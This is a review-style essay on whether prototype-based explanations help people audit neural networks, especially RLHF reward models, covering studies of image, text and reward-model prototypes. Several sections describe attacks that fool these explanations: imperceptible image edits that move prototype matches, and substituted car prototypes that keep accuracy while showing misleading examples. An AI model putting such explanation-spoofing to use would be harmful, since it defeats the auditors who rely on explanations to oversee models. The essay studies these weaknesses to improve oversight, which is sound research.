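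The prototypes' average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence of better explanations because R3 selects for the same reward. On a separate measure, the share of the strongest activation that falls on the bird rose from 73.2 to 86.8 percent, which shows that the prototypes shifted away from the background.

People in this study fixed a visible flaw that was described in the rubric. Li and colleagues also point out that a network may use texture or contrast in ways that look confusing but help it classify birds, and that raters would mark such prototypes down. With a reward model, raters might also make the opposite error. If they like confident, well-formatted answers, they might give high marks to a prototype that represents a bias toward those answers.

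### Splitting a prototype that mixes two things

Some prototypes look wrong because they stand for two things at once, such as a bird's head and its wing. Deleting such a prototype would discard useful information. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a system that lets users split the prototype instead. It shows the user the ten training patches that activate the prototype most strongly, and the user sorts them into concept A, concept B or something else. The system then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each concept, but keeps the rest of the image network fixed.

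The researchers recruited 54 people online, 18 each for photographs of birds, cars and pets. For each collection, an algorithm had chosen the ten prototypes whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups. Participants judged whether each prototype was inconsistent. If it was, they sorted its patches and then said whether the two resulting prototypes were more consistent than the original.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between users on sorting |
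|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

The task took six to ten minutes on average. Agreement was probably low for pets because some pet prototypes contained more than two concepts, which the system can't yet separate in a single step. Participants also judged splits based on their own sorting, which may have made them more generous.

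On bird images, the researchers measured how often a prototype's patches showed the same body part. The rate rose from 0.84 to 0.90 when the algorithm did the sorting itself, and classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. In an artificial dataset with many more splits, accuracy gradually declined.

Participants again fixed a visible flaw that an algorithm had selected for them, and the flaw was in the explanation's readability. Splitting a prototype could still be useful in an audit. For example, a reward model's prototype might stand for answers that are both polite and long. If an auditor sorted those answers by length and the system trained a copy of the prototype on each group, the copies' weights could show whether the model rewards length separately from politeness. No one appears to have tried this with text.

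### Foreseeing what a model will do

Prototypes might also help people learn a model's habits and so anticipate its mistakes. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that ties an agent's prototypes to real training instances, and reports a test of this idea in a car-racing game. One group of 25 people saw pictures of prototype situations for the agent's actions, such as accelerating. Another 25 read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 situations.

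Ten situations came from the standard game. The car handled them safely, and the two groups gave them similar ratings. The other ten had new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed. The group with prototypes gave these lower safety ratings, which were closer to what happened, while the other group tended to overestimate the car. The prototypes improved participants' judgement without raising their reported confidence overall, which is a good combination for an auditor.

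The study is small, and the researchers report the ratings only as plots. Every familiar situation was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so a person who distrusted anything unusual would have been right each time. Pictures of ordinary driving may therefore have made the new roads and obstacles stand out without teaching participants much about the car. Participants predicted behaviour but were not asked to identify or repair a flaw.

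For text, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) describe a similar system in *Proto-lm*. It gives each token of a text an attention weight, averages the token embeddings using these weights and compares the result with prototypes. To display a prototype, Proto-lm finds the nearest training text of the same class and shades its words by attention weight, so the reader sees a whole example and which words counted most. Unlike ProtoPNet, Proto-lm does not move the prototype to this text, so the text is close to the prototype but not identical to it. Xie et al. call the interpretation of text prototypes an open problem.

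Online workers tried to work out the classifier's decisions on two tasks, telling positive from negative film reviews and judging whether a sentence answers a question. They saw 50 examples from each task, each with its five most similar prototypes, and matched the classifier's decision 90 percent of the time on the reviews and 92 percent on the questions. The figures were 87.3 and 90.3 percent with LIME, a common method that estimates how much each word contributed, and 42.3 and 48.7 percent with randomly chosen prototypes.

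The comparison with random prototypes makes the method look better than it is. Both tasks have two possible answers, so scores below 50 percent suggest that the random prototypes confused people. The best classifiers were right at least about 95 percent of the time, so a worker who ignored the prototypes and answered correctly would have matched nearly all of the classifiers' decisions. Workers only predicted the model's behaviour, mostly in cases where the model was right.

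*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) provides a harder test. It presents a classifier that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles as accurately as the language model it is built on. All the information used for a decision passes through 20 prototypes. One prototype represents every sentence without propaganda, because those sentences have little else in common. To explain a decision, the system shows the training sentences closest to the most influential prototypes. Early versions of the prototypes were nearly interchangeable. The five sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes included only 17 different sentences in total. Normalizing the distances raised that number to 88.

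Das and colleagues collected 540 responses from online workers about 20 sentences. They chose the sentences so that the classifier got half of them wrong, and told the participants this. To estimate the effect of a better or worse classifier, they reanalysed the responses with different proportions of right and wrong predictions.

| What participants saw | Share who judged the sentence correctly |
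|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 59% |
| Five random training sentences | 44% |
| Prototype examples, classifier always wrong | 38% |
| Prototype examples and prediction, classifier always wrong | 26% |
| Prototype examples and prediction, classifier right 75% of the time | 67% |
| Prototype examples and prediction, classifier always right | 84% |

When the classifier was right half the time, participants did worse with its examples than with the sentence alone. Das and colleagues conclude that the value of the examples depends on how accurate the model is. This seriously limits their use in an audit, where the cases that matter are those the model gets wrong. In those cases the examples led people towards the model's error, a pattern that experiments on over-reliance have studied more directly.

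Participants also tried to guess the classifier's decision from the examples. They did only a little better than chance, guessing correctly 50 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent with random sentences and an expected 40 percent from guessing alone. They did better when the classifier was right (57 percent) than when it was wrong (43 percent). The study did not include a flaw for them to find or fix.

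### Prototypes as a warning

The most recent argument for prototypes concerns models of tabular data, such as records of loan applicants. Explanations of such models usually list how much each column contributed. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that these lists demand too much calculation from non-specialists, and that prototypes should come first. People already think in terms of typical cases, so they can quickly compare a prototype with their own idea of one. If the two don't match, the surprise prompts them to examine the model more carefully.

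They prefer prototypes that cover only a few columns. For example, a model of house prices might have one for large new homes near the city centre, which makes sense as a description of luxury property. A credit model might have one for applicants numbered between 1,000 and 5,000 who applied after noon. Nobody would consider this a sound reason to refuse a loan, so the prototype would expose a bad rule even if the model's accuracy was high.

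The paper uses invented examples to argue that prototypes can reveal unknown flaws, and it includes no experiment. The argument also works best when a bad rule looks odd. An applicant number is obviously irrelevant to credit risk, but if a reward model favoured length, its prototypes might be both long and good, and an auditor might see nothing wrong with them.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also warn that accurate prototype models often need many prototypes, and that showing too many overloads people's working memory and defeats the purpose. ProtoPNet had 2,000 bird prototypes before pruning, and Proto-lm's accuracy kept improving up to about 1,000. Whole examples are also hard to read when they come from a table with hundreds of columns, because a person has to read the columns one by one and can't take them in like a picture. Long chatbot answers have the same problem, so a reward model's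 prototypes might have to be short passages.

They also recommend using prototypes alongside other explanations, including ones that show what change to the input would reverse a decision. They say the claimed benefits for human thinking are largely unproven in demanding real-world settings, and they want future studies to measure whether an explanation makes people more suspicious when the model is wrong.

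## The case that prototypes mislead

The arguments for prototypes assume that a person who compares a new input with a stored example sees the same similarity that the network computed. Critics reply that training does not guarantee this, because it shapes the embeddings to predict labels or preferences, not to match human perception. Any gap between the similarity the network computes and the one a person sees is a perceptual mismatch.

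Suppose a reward model's embeddings have two numbers, correctness, from 0 to 1, and length, from 0 to 3. Length has the wider range because it was more useful for predicting labellers' choices. A new answer is wrong but long, so its embedding is (0, 3). One prototype comes from a correct, long answer at (1, 3) and has a high score. Another comes from a wrong, short answer at (0, 0) and has a low score. The squared distances are 1 and 9, so Proto-RM's formula would give the correct answer 99.97 percent of the weight. The wrong answer would get a high score, and the overseer would be shown a correct answer as the reason.

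This explanation is accurate about the calculation, because the prototype did produce the score. But the match is a spurious similarity, one based on a feature irrelevant to quality, in this case length. An overseer who sees that the prototype is a correct answer may assume that the match was based on correctness. Most of the evidence that prototypes can mislead people in this way comes from studies that used images.

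### Moving a match without visibly changing the picture

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. If the network's ratings depend on different features from the ones a person uses, the person can understand a match only by interpreting the embeddings, which prototypes were supposed to make unnecessary. The researchers showed that the network can give high similarity to patches that look different to people and low similarity to patches that look alike.

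Researchers trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different underlying image network, on a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. They then used an algorithm to alter photographs that the network classified correctly, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. Over 40 rounds of small adjustments, the algorithm lowered a prototype's similarity to the place where it had matched and raised its similarity to a place the researchers chose. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the bird's head. After the change, it matched the stomach with even higher similarity, and the network still named the right species.

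To see how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five strongest matches. At least one match moved in 99.5 percent of the photographs with one image network and 93.0 percent with another. Training the networks on altered photographs reduced these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points.

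This experiment requires an attacker, and researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Noise of the same size, designed to change the predicted label instead of the prototype match, reduced the two networks' accuracy to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising", but it does show that a prototype explanation is as fragile as the network it relies on.

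Reinforcement learning acts somewhat like an attack on the reward model, even when nobody means harm, because it changes a chatbot's answers in whatever way raises the score. If the score were a sum of similarities to prototypes, training would raise those similarities whether or not people could see the answers becoming more like the prototypes. But text can't be changed invisibly, as a photograph can, so the similarities would have to rise through changes in wording that a careful reader could notice.

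### A bad rule that the prototypes did not show

In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, and left the rest alone. JPEG compression leaves faint traces that people barely see. This could easily happen by accident if a developer collected photographs from several sources.

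The trained networks found strong and sensible-looking matches in compressed test photographs, such as one bird's head with another's. The similarities dropped sharply, and by different proportions, when the researchers showed the networks uncompressed versions of the same photographs, and the prototypes that had matched best were often no longer the best. Accuracy was 80 to 82 percent when the test photographs had the same compression pattern as the training photographs, but 45 to 50 percent when none of them had the extra compression.

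The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. A person looking at the matches would have seen two similar heads and no sign that compression played a part. Compression was a spurious clue like the coloured squares that Donnelly and colleagues planted in their bird photographs, except that a person can see a coloured square. A prototype can reveal a spurious feature only if the feature is visible in the example and the viewer considers it as a possible reason for the match.

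Developers can fix this problem by compressing a random half of all training images, regardless of species, but they have to suspect compression first. With that change, accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76 to 78 percent, and the similarities became much steadier, though not completely steady.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but do not reject them altogether. They expect the most trouble in areas like medical imaging, where people can't easily tell that a match makes no sense. A senseless match between long written answers may also be harder to spot than one between pictures of birds.

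### Birds explained by cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much a classifier's accuracy depends on having sensible examples. They used ProtoViT, a more recent design that also projects its prototypes onto real training patches. After training it on birds, they replaced every prototype with the embedding of the closest patch from a collection of car photographs, then fine-tuned the model for ten more passes through the data. For comparison, they trained other models that used car photographs for the projection step from the start.

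| Underlying network | Bird prototypes | Cars used during training | Cars substituted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% |

The CaiT model lost only 1.5 points of accuracy after the substitution, although every example it could show was part of a car. The DeiT-Small model's explanation for labeling a photograph as a least auklet, a small seabird, matched the bird's eye to a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

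These prototypes are readable, since anyone can recognize a headlight, but they don't explain how the model identifies auklets. The classifier measures distances from a point, and the prototype picture is whatever image lies at that point. The car patches were close enough to the old prototypes for the distances to remain useful, and the final layer could adjust to the rest of the change. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the displayed examples mean what they seem to mean.

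The choice of examples still made some difference. Models that used cars from the start lost 9 to 16 points, and the smallest model lost 6.7 points even with the more careful substitution. Some matches also had a visible basis. For example, blue birds matched blue parts of cars, which suggests that the model relied heavily on colour. The car makes this easier to see than another bird would, because two blue birds both have beaks, wings and feathers, and a viewer might attribute the match to any of these.

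Baniecki and Biecek also tried a substitution that an auditor would be less likely to notice than cars in a bird classifier. They used patches from 13 kinds of bird that were not among the 200 species, and the three models in the table were 85.6, 84.2 and 79.7 percent accurate. An auditor would have had little reason to object to these explanations, because they still showed birds. The researchers attribute this risk to confirmation bias, since people who expect to see a resemblance tend to find one, and they warn of a "false sense of security".

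The substitution requires full access to the model and does not work on designs without a projection step, such as PIP-Net. However, Baniecki and Biecek found that an attacker can make PIP-Net change its decisions while its explanations conceal the cause.

The car experiment is also relevant to reward models that nobody has tampered with. Proto-RM's prototypes come without texts, so an auditor would have to search some collection for the nearest real answers. The search would always return something, however poor the match. If the collection contained only customer-service conversations, every prototype would seem to represent customer service. A large distance to the nearest answer could indicate a poor match, but the auditor would need to know what distance is normal.

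### Ten prototypes are seldom enough

Even if every match looked right, a short list of matches might not account for the decision. ProtoPNet compares each photograph with up to 2,000 prototypes, but its explanations usually show only the ten strongest matches. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, tested whether such lists are sufficient. An explanation is sufficient if every input that fits the facts it gives must get the same label.

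They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical classifier that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. Like ProtoPNet, it scores each species by a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the prototypes.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in photo A | Similarity in photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
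| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Photo A gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier labels it a royal penguin. An explanation limited to the strongest match shows only a royal beak with a similarity of 8. Photo B has the same strongest match, and therefore the same explanation, but it gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the classifier labels it an emperor penguin.

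Showing the two strongest matches in photo A, the royal beak at 8 and the emperor neck patch at 3, would be enough to establish the label, because the viewer also knows that no other match exceeds 3. Even if the hidden matches favored the emperor as much as possible, with 3 for its beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the royal crest, the emperor would get 81 points and the royal penguin 95, so the label can't change. The neck patch counts against the label, but it belongs in the explanation because it limits how strong the hidden matches can be.

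Soria and colleagues applied this test to ProtoPNets trained on seven image collections. For each image, they added matches in order of strength until the label was certain. Handwritten digits needed 8.8 matches on average, cars 24.9, pets 77.7 and birds 239.3. Six of the seven collections needed more than ten. For those six, the usual display of ten matches typically leaves open whether the hidden prototypes could have changed the label, even though the display looks like a complete explanation.

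Explanations were longer when the model was wrong. For cars, explaining a correct label took 12.3 matches on average, and explaining an incorrect one took 140.6. Soria and colleagues suggest treating length as a sign of uncertainty, which could help an auditor decide which cases to check. But this pattern also makes short displays least complete when the model is wrong.

Sufficiency is a strict standard because it covers every combination of similarities that the displayed facts allow, including many that no real photograph would produce. A milder test is to delete all but the ten strongest matches and check whether the model makes the same decision. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) ran this test on bird photographs in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. ProtoPNet kept most of its decisions. ProtoPool, a design in which species share prototypes,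 kept only 12 percent with ten prototypes and 39 percent with 100 of its 202 prototypes. How misleading a short list is therefore depends heavily on the design.

When a display shows only some of a reward model's prototypes, the ones left out might be enough to reverse the ranking of two answers. If the score is a simple sum of the prototypes' contributions, the display can at least include the total contribution of the omitted ones. An overseer would then know how much of the score the visible examples account for.

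### How people judge the matches

Davoodi and colleagues also asked people whether they saw the resemblances the networks had computed. They trained six prototype methods on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs, and recruited online workers who had passed a qualification test. In one task, the workers judged whether the patch a prototype displayed was a relevant part of the animal or car. In another, they judged whether the prototype and the matching region of a new photograph showed the same thing. Both tasks presented two candidates at a time, and workers could accept one, both or neither. In a third task, they saw a photograph's ten strongest matches and guessed the model's decision.

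| Method | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. No method did better than 43 percent on matches, even though the researchers used the prototypes that mattered most for each decision. Evidently, people can find a prototype clear and still not see the resemblance in its matches. Davoodi and colleagues note that these results agree with HIVE, an earlier set of human tests, and with Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

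The exact percentages depend on how strict the workers were. Davoodi and colleagues included ACE, a method that groups image patches by concept without classifying anything, and workers accepted only 30.6 percent of the pairs it had grouped together. The workers may have been strict, or ACE's groups may be poor, but in either case the prototype methods did at most 12 percentage points better.

People guessed most of the model's decisions correctly in the third task, but they could have done so without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with a number for its species or car model and a confidence rating, so a worker could have picked the number that appeared most often, with the highest confidence. ProtoPool's results fit this explanation. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so the researchers listed three numbers for each, and correct guesses fell to 48.8 percent. The task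 also included only photographs for which the ten strongest matches reproduced the model's decision. Correctly predicting a model's output from its explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person understands why the examples matched.

Davoodi and colleagues also observed that a network can be accurate even when images don't convincingly resemble the prototypes they are matched to. TesNet classified seven kinds of cats and dogs with about 88 percent accuracy using a single prototype for each, but the matches looked very poor. To be classified correctly, a photograph of a fox only has to be closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it isn't close to any of them or the reason is one people wouldn't recognize. Training on preferences is similar, because the reward model only has to rank the chosen answer above the rejected one.

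### Designs that aim for agreement

Defenders of prototypes can reply that most of these results concern older designs that were not trained to match human judgments of similarity. By contrast, before PIP-Net learns to classify, it is trained to assign the same prototypes to two altered versions of the same photograph. This teaches it to ignore some differences that people ignore, at least those the developers thought to include.

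Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues published the newest reply, *DisParQ*, in October 2026. Their method takes an image network that learned without labels or text, leaves it unchanged, and learns a dictionary of 1,024 prototypes. It describes each image with at most 16 of them. Every location in the image belongs to exactly one prototype, such as a wheel, and a separate code records what that particular wheel looks like. A decoder then has to reproduce the original network's summary of the image from this description alone. The description preserves nearly everything needed to classify images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, was 83.2 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for the original network.

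Pardyl and colleagues tested how often 120 people agreed with a model about which part of an image matched a prototype. Participants saw image patches that represented one prototype, then a new image with four marked regions. They had to pick the region that the model matched to the prototype, or answer that none fitted. This tests perceptual mismatch fairly directly, because a person can succeed only by seeing roughly the resemblance that the model computes. Participants chose correctly 69 percent of the time with DisParQ, 60 percent with PIP-Net and 52 percent with CFM, a method built on a network trained with images and text. Guessing would be correct at most 25 percent of the time.

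Designers can evidently improve agreement. But people still missed about three matches in ten with the best method, and on bird photographs DisParQ was hardly better than PIP-Net (65.0 against 63.6 percent). Participants also rated how consistently each prototype showed the same feature. DisParQ got the highest ratings overall, but all three methods got similarly low ratings on the most varied collection. The percentages can't be compared with the 43 percent in the earlier study, because picking the best of four regions is easier than deciding whether a match is good enough.

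Pardyl and colleagues also address the worry about long explanations. They removed prototypes from an image's description one at a time and measured how much the predicted class's score fell. In the examples they examined, the four most important prototypes accounted for 56 to 100 percent of these falls. However, the model also relies on the codes for appearance. Accuracy dropped by 12.2 points without them, so a viewer who learns only that the model found a wheel is missing part of the basis for its decision.

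Better agreement between people and a reward model about which answers are alike would not show that the model has a good rule. Pardyl and colleagues warn that even visually coherent concepts may encode spurious correlations. People and the model could agree that two answers are alike because both answers are confident and neatly formatted, and the score could still be wrong. An auditor would, however, be able to see the feature the answers share.

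### From pictures to text

ProtoPNet marks the matching region in a photograph, and a viewer can compare two bird heads in a second or two. Proto-RM and XRLHF use a single embedding for a whole answer, so they can't show which part of the answer matched, and a person has to guess which shared property mattered. Because almost any two fluent answers have something in common, a bad match between texts is less likely to look absurd than a bird matched to a car, and it may suggest the wrong reason for the score.

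Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that people draw wrong conclusions from sets of similar sentences. Google's language model BERT represents a sentence with 768 numbers, called neurons. To learn what individual neurons stood for, the researchers ranked the sentences in a collection by one neuron's value and read the top ten.

Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a business card. Each list suggested a clear interpretation, but the three interpretations were unrelated.

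Other neurons behaved the same way. Two people independently read each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had picked it. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, but in only 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Both readers also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 numbers. A convincing pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own.

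Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each collection fills its own region of the embedding space, so the highest-ranked sentences come from a different region in each collection. Sentences that lie close together tend to share a subject, so the top ten usually have a theme whatever the direction. People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One reader reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40 sets.

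The experiment tested directions in an ordinary language model, whereas a prototype is a point. This difference partly favours prototypes, because the result confirms that nearby sentences tend to be related. But a reward model's final layer multiplies the embedding by a list of weights, which is a direction in the study's sense. Reading the answers that a reward model scores highest is therefore much like reading the top sentences for neuron 221. An auditor who read the top answers from only one collection might mistake a theme of that collection for something the model rewards.

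The same caution applies to the real texts that stand in for a prototype, because a new answer may resemble them in some way other than their common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking any interpretation on several collections of text. They found that some patterns do hold across collections. Of the pairs they formed from 915 common words and the neurons, 1.9 percent showed the same kind of pattern in all four collections, with the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose.

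Text prototypes also have some evidence in their favour. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested whether small changes of wording or spelling cause errors in classifiers that use prototypes. The changes, such as replacing "breeze" with "wind" or adding odd characters to a word, were meant to preserve the meaning. The researchers generated them with five standard methods and tested several classification tasks, including film reviews and news articles. Classifiers with prototypes kept more of their correct predictions than the same language models without prototypes. Training an ordinary language model on altered texts helped even more, but that requires extra data.

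The gain depended on how the researchers set up the prototypes. Classifiers became less robust when they had few prototypes or when training pulled examples tightly around each prototype. This is awkward for auditing, because a few prototypes with compact groups of examples would probably be the easiest to read.

Sourati and colleagues measured whether predictions stayed the same, but did not ask people whether the matches made sense. In the experiment with bird photographs, the match moved from the head to the stomach even though the label stayed the same. A reward model could likewise give a reworded answer the same score but match it to a different stored answer. To trust the examples, an auditor would need to know that the same ones still appear after a harmless rewording and that other readers also see the resemblance.

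## The case that examples need contrasts and tests

A prototype is a whole answer, but an auditor needs to know which of its attributes led to the score. Even an auditor who sees the same resemblance that the reward model computed can't always tell. Suppose a reward model has learned either to score long answers 3 and short ones 1, or to score correct answers 3 and wrong ones 0.

| Answer | Score if the rule rewards length | Score if the rule rewards correctness |
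|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 3 | 3 |
| Long and wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Short and correct | 1 | 3 |

A long, correct answer fits both rules, so ten more prototypes like it wouldn't help tell them apart. If the best answers in the training data tend to be long, most high-scoring prototypes will have this problem. The score of either of the other two answers would help distinguish the rules. Each of those answers also forms a contrast pair with the prototype, because they differ in one attribute.

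A real reward model may combine several rules. If its score were the average of these two, the three answers would score 3, 1.5 and 2. Comparing the prototype with the long, wrong answer would show that correctness matters, but an auditor who stopped there could miss that length also adds a point. Auditors therefore need a separate contrast for each attribute that might matter.

Some researchers therefore want to keep examples but add cases that differ from them in informative ways. Those cases can come from existing data or from editing an answer.

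### Cases that the prototypes leave out

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that people over-generalize from typical examples and should also see "criticisms", the cases that those examples represent badly. The paper's algorithm, MMD-critic, picks both prototypes and criticisms from a dataset.

It starts from a measure of similarity, k, which is 1 for identical examples and close to 0 for very different ones. To choose m prototypes from n examples, it looks for the set with the highest value of

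J = (2/nm) × (sum of k over all pairs of an example and a prototype) − (1/m²) × (sum of k over all pairs of prototypes)

The first part is large when the prototypes lie close to many examples. The second part penalizes prototypes that resemble one another, and it also includes each prototype's similarity to itself. The set with the highest J also has the lowest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much the prototypes as a group differ from the whole dataset. Checking every set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one prototype at a time, picking the one that raises J most.

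Suppose a dataset has nine long, correct answers, nine short, wrong ones and two long, wrong ones. For simplicity, let k be 1 for two answers of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two long, correct prototypes give J = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. One long, correct prototype and one short, wrong one give J = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the highest value for any two answers. But both rules in the table would rank the long, correct prototype above the short, wrong one, so this pair doesn't distinguish between the rules.

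To find criticisms, MMD-critic computes for every example

f = average similarity to the whole dataset − average similarity to the prototypes

For both the long, correct answers and the short, wrong ones, f is 9/20 − 1/2 = −0.05. For the long, wrong answers, it is 2/20 − 0 = 0.10. The algorithm picks examples with the largest absolute values of f, with an extra term that favours variety among them. Here it would pick a long, wrong answer, which distinguishes the two rules.

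This works only if the similarity measure separates correct answers from wrong ones. If an auditor used the embeddings of a reward model that ignored correctness, the long, wrong answers would look like the long, correct ones, and the algorithm would not single them out. The auditor would do better to measure similarity with a different network. Kim and colleagues designed MMD-critic to summarize data, and they list its use for evaluating models as future work.

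Criticisms are unusual cases, so a criticism and a prototype seldom make a good contrast pair. For one collection of dog photographs, the algorithm picked black-and-white pictures, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes as criticisms. A photograph of a dog in a costume differs from a typical one in many ways.

Kim and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which people saw six related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of them.

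| What participants saw of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen photographs | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the photographs | 56% | 1.86 |

Criticisms seem to have made people slower and more accurate, but the evidence is very weak. Jitkrittum (2017) noted in journal club slides that the study had only three or four participants. Accuracy with prototypes alone had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so the 12.5-point advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. In the published NIPS reviews (2016), one referee pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. The participants learned to recognize groups of animals, which is easier than working out what a model rewards.

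### Typical drawings and similar drawings

*The effects of example-based explanations in a machine learning interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019), a much larger study, compared typical examples with contrasting ones. The researchers showed explanations to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognize it. Normative explanations showed typical training drawings of the object the user had tried to draw, while comparative explanations showed similar training drawings of other objects.

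When the network failed to recognize a drawing, users who received normative explanations felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve users' opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because these explanations sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

An auditor might learn more from the comparative drawings, which could show what the network had confused, even though they made a worse impression. The typical drawings raised users' opinion of the network just after it had made a mistake. But the study measured how people felt about the system and did not test whether either kind of example helped them find a fault.

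### Changing one property of a picture

Researchers can make a contrasting case instead of searching for one. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a way to do this for ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that compares patches of photographs. An algorithm changes an image's hue, saturation, shape, texture or contrast and measures how far the image's similarity to a prototype falls. If a blue bird still matches a prototype after the algorithm turns the bird purple, hue was not important to the match.

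One prototype looked green, so a person would probably have searched new photographs for something green. The test showed that ProtoPNet was matching the prototype's dotted pattern, using texture, contrast and shape, and that hue hardly mattered. The prototype was accurate and readable, but without the test it would probably have misled people about the reason for the match.

The same approach could show why an answer matches one of Proto-RM's prototypes. Someone could shorten the answer or make it less polite and then recompute its distances to the prototypes. Researchers who study reward models have mostly measured how an edit changes the score rather than these distances.

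### Fifteen ways to edit an answer

Jiang and colleagues explain why a reward model scored one answer above another by having GPT-4o edit both answers along 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words, then makes changes around them, so most of the answer stays the same. It makes the higher-scoring answer worse and the lower-scoring answer better, and the reward model scores the edited answers.

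Suppose a reward model gives the two original answers scores of 3 and 1. If making the first answer less correct lowers its score to 0.5, the ranking flips, and Jiang and colleagues call the edited answer a counterfactual. If making the first answer less polite instead lowers its score to 2, the ranking stays the same, and they call the edited answer a semifactual. They repeat this for many comparisons and calculate how often changing each attribute flips the ranking.

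Flip rates depend on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the higher score by 1 flips the ranking if the gap was 0.5 but not if it was 2. A low flip rate can mean that an attribute doesn't affect the reward model's scores, or just that most of the original gaps were large.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small open reward models, using 150 human comparisons from each of three collections. They counted how often it could flip the ranking both by worsening the preferred answer and by improving the other one. The method did both for 80 percent of comparisons about helpfulness, 69 percent of those about harmlessness and 33 percent of those from HelpSteer2. Answers in HelpSteer2 are much longer, at about 800 words, and a small edit probably has less effect on a long answer. Two simpler ways of generating edits succeeded for at most 26 percent of comparisons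 in any collection.

The most interesting result resembles the example with two rules. Two of the reward models, v1 and v2, had the same architecture but different training data. In one comparison, both scored an answer that declined to reveal private information about a phone number above one that tried to identify the number's owner. The five edits that lowered v1's score most, which included edits to appropriateness and assertiveness, each flipped its ranking. Only the edits to sensitivity and informativeness flipped v2's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference has "a more trustworthy basis" because it depends more on protecting private information.

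That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Three of the five most influential attributes were the same for both models, and v1 may have flipped more often because its original scores were closer together. But the edits revealed a difference that the ranking could not. V2's overall sensitivity to harmful content also fits its training, since it was the only one of the three models trained on the harmlessness comparisons.

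Edits also exposed undesirable behaviour in v2. The model correctly gave a higher score to an answer that avoided a question about betting on dog fights, but the score rose further when GPT-4o made that answer disrespectful or added incorrect information. Two larger reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, also scored disrespectful edits higher.

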